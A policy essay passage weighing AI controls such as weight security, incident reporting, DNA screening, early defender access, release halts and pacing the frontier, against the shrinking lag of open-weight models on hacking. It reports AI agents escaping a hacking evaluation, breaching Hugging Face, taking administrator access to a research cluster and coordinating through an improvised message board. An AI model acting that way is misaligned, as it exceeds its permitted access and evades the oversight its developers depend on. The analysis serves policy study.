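Controls on a few American companies would achieve little if attackers could soon download an equally good model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

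Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. But *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. That agrees with a CAISI test that, according to Signal and Syntax, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May.

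If the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking also applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. The Economist, in an editorial that Mint republished, thought Chinese developers might take longer to match Mythos, because they have fewer chips and American companies are making distillation harder. But it thought these obstacles would delay them by only months, or a year at most.

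Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that capabilities spread, but doesn't conclude that delay is pointless. Like Hanson, she expects any given level of capability to get harder to control as its cost falls. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

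Toner instead proposes using what she calls the *adaptation buffer*, the time between when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. During the buffer, people can improve the security of power and water systems, build better defensive software, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines. She supports limited delays that lengthen the buffer, though on this view how useful a delay is depends on the defences people build during it. She thinks trying to deny access indefinitely would fail and would require more and more surveillance.

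Defenders' access during the delay therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a new model can find 300 serious flaws in a hospital group's software, the hospitals can repair 50 a month, and an equally good open-weight model will appear in six months. If the hospitals get the new model immediately, they finish just in time. If officials withhold it from everyone for two months, the hospitals repair only 200 flaws before the open-weight model appears, and attackers can use that model to look for the other 100. A delay that applied only to the public would not have slowed the hospitals' repairs. The June order against Anthropic's models imposed the harmful kind of delay, at least until officials restored access for some institutions.

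Toner admits the buffer could be too short, especially if AI advances very quickly or several new dangers arrive together. She also says her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which came from a developer's own unreleased model, can happen before the buffer begins.

The Economist also objects to long confinement, but on the grounds that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually. If regulators held back several generations of models, it argues, the few people with access would become very powerful and the eventual release would cause chaos. Toner puts more emphasis on preparing before a capability spreads, and The Economist on letting people get used to it, but both arguments favour short delays over long ones.

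### What each control asks of officials

| Control | What officials must judge | Who bears most of the cost | Does it still help once open-weight models catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Whether a developer's security is good enough | The developer | Only for newer models |
| Incident reporting | Whether an event counts as an incident | The developer | Yes, for incidents at companies that must report |
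| Screening DNA orders | Which sequences are dangerous and which buyers are legitimate | DNA suppliers and some researchers | Yes |
| Early access for defenders | Who counts as a defender | The developer, and defenders who are left out | Yes, because repaired flaws stay repaired |
| Testing before release | How to test a model and what the result means | The developer, and users who have to wait | Partly, as a warning of what is coming |
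| Power to halt a release | Whether a delay would prevent more harm than it causes | Everyone who would have used the model | No |
| Limit on capability growth | Whether the danger justifies slowing the whole field | Developers and everyone who would benefit from better models | Only if foreign developers slow down too |

*Protecting model weights* is the easiest of these controls to justify. Nobody can get stolen weights back, and a court is unlikely to punish a thief who works for a foreign government. Officials don't need to know how dangerous the model is. They can test the developer's security by hiring a team to try to steal the weights, although a failed attempt wouldn't prove that a better team would fail too. Demanding too much security wastes the developer's money and slows its researchers, but users such as hospitals don't lose access to the model.

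The Hugging Face breach strengthened the case for securing model weights. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, and it later tightened access to model weights. If a company can't keep its own test agents out of a research cluster, it has good reason to worry about foreign spies. Securing weights doesn't affect developers that choose to publish them, but it can prevent thieves from releasing weights that other developers keep private.

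*Incident reporting* also requires little judgement if the law defines an incident by what happened. Officials can establish whether an AI system entered another organisation's computers without permission, without having to evaluate the model. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, wrote that the public learned of the breach only because both companies chose to disclose it, and that no existing policy on frontier risks would have required them to tell even the government. California's SB 53 already requires reports of critical safety incidents, so if she is right, its definition is too narrow to cover this breach.

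But a duty that applied only to completed break-ins would have added little in this case, because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it. Earlier warnings would have been more useful. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network, and staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A law could require developers to report when an AI system escapes from a test environment, even if it harms nobody.

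Developers also have to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three only when it reviewed its records, and a company that never checked would have had nothing to report. A reporting rule should therefore specify which records developers keep and how often they review them. It should also fit with other laws, since HSF Kramer warns that organisations handling such an incident should already expect to face several legal deadlines at once.

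*Screening DNA orders* has the advantage of controlling DNA sales rather than AI, so it applies whether the buyer got advice from a closed model, an open-weight one or a textbook. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the buyer is. Toner suggests expanding such screening along the lines of the rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

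Hong and colleagues' trial didn't cover acquiring materials, so its results don't show how well screening would work. But the value of screening doesn't depend on whether AI helps novices a little or a lot. Officials would need advice from biologists, and a list of known dangers can miss new ones, as the chemical weapons lists missed Novichok. Wrongly flagging an order would delay some research, but a phone call could often resolve the mistake. Convicting the person who started an epidemic doesn't undo it, so even people who would otherwise rely on punishment have reason to support screening.

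### Letting defenders in first

Giving defenders early access to a model is a good choice when officials don't know whom to believe about its abilities. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics said Anthropic was exaggerating, and that some noted GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Defenders needed the head start if Anthropic was right, and if the sceptics were right, the public waited a little longer for a model not much better than one it already had.

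The Economist supports the same basic arrangement, in which a developer has its model evaluated, releases it to trusted institutions and then releases it to everyone. It wants formal rules to replace the improvised deals of June 2026. Elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept and then stay out of individual cases. Industry bodies under government supervision would do the evaluations, as they do much of the oversight in finance and electric power.

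Choosing which institutions get early access is the difficult part. The list needs to be long enough to include hospitals, but each added organisation increases the risk that one will leak access to spies. Officials can make some of these choices without understanding AI, because governments already know which organisations run hospitals, power stations and water systems. They could also require developers to publish the criteria for access and a date by which access will widen. Without a date, temporary early access could become a permanent privilege for large companies.

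### Testing and the power to stop a release

Testing before release requires more expertise, but the government need not supply it. A law could require a developer to let an independent organisation test its model and publish the results, without any official deciding whether the model had passed. Defenders and legislators would still learn what attackers might soon be able to do. If officials also set a pass mark, they would have to deal with the problems of harnesses and cheating that made GPT-5.6 Sol hard to score.

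A single test at release isn't enough. The newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one AISI had tested a month before, and the attack on Hugging Face was carried out mainly by a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Toner proposes regularly running the usual pre-release tests on the best models inside each company, perhaps every quarter.

This weakens the argument in an Observer opinion piece that governments should slow the release of AI models but not their development. The piece compares models to new drugs, which companies can develop freely but must test before selling. But OpenAI's agents left the laboratory on their own, which a new drug can't normally do.

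They also did it during a test of their hacking skills. A law that required more tests would create more opportunities for such accidents unless it also required developers to contain the models. Officials with ordinary knowledge of computer networks could check some of that containment. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic blamed its incidents on a configuration error that had left test environments connected to the internet.

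A power to halt a release is much harder to justify when officials know little. Lawfare described export controls as already working like a kill switch for frontier models, with serious due process problems. Published criteria would reduce those problems. Officials might be allowed to act only if an independent tester had seen the model complete a named task, such as taking over The Last Ones, and no model already on the market could do the same. An order could exempt vetted defenders, and it could expire after a few months because an open-weight model might have caught up by then.

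Even simple criteria leave room for mistakes. The newer Mythos Preview took over the network in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time, so an official who concluded that Mythos Preview was twice as dangerous could easily be wrong. More attempts would give a clearer answer. Officials would also have to test the alternatives, including open-weight models. CAISI has begun to do this, and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

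As the liability example showed, officials can badly misjudge the size of a possible disaster and still improve matters, but only if the restriction helps. They can't assume that restricting a model's hacking ability helps, because defenders need the same ability. A halt is easier to defend for a model that gives detailed help with dangerous pathogens, since few people have a legitimate need for that help and the Misuse-Use Tradeoff is much more favourable. An ill-informed government could reasonably hold the power to order a halt in emergencies of that kind, if its orders lasted only a short time and a court could review them.

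### Slowing the frontier itself

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would limit how fast capabilities grow, including those of models that companies use only internally. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and their main worry is existential risk, not ordinary misuse. They wrote soon after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI. They call their four options tentative:

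- **A temporary pause:** companies could not improve their best models. One way to enforce this would be to make them use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
- **Minimum shares of computing power:** a company might have to use 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results it publishes. That would leave 5% for everything else.
- **A cap on AI that does AI research:** companies could use only models that had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
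- **A maximum level of risk:** outside assessors would check that a company stayed below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month.

Officials need less judgment to enforce the cruder options. An auditor with access to a company's records can check how it used its computers without deciding how dangerous its models are. Lifland and colleagues think the limit on risk would be best if a government implemented it well, but they concede that it is "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" because risk assessment is subjective. A limit of 1% a month would also allow a risk of about 11% over a year, and no established method can distinguish a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

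An ill-informed official could therefore enforce a pause, but that doesn't mean the pause would do more good than harm. It would deny better models to doctors, scientists and defenders. It could also shrink the adaptation buffer, because open-weight developers abroad could catch up while American frontier developers were paused. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies would slow down too, since they would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced research to steal. That is plausible, but even slower progress abroad could close the gap during a pause.

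The case for a limit on growth therefore depends mostly on the danger that AI systems will escape human control, which neither punishing misuse nor Toner's buffer addresses. The Hugging Face breach showed that agents can escape and do limited damage, but not how likely a catastrophe is. A government that can't estimate that likelihood could make an enormous mistake either by imposing a limit or by refusing to. The case for preparing for a possible limit is stronger, because Lifland and colleagues say preparation would make any later limit more effective and less costly. The government could start by training auditors to check how companies use their computing power, which would put little burden on people who use AI.
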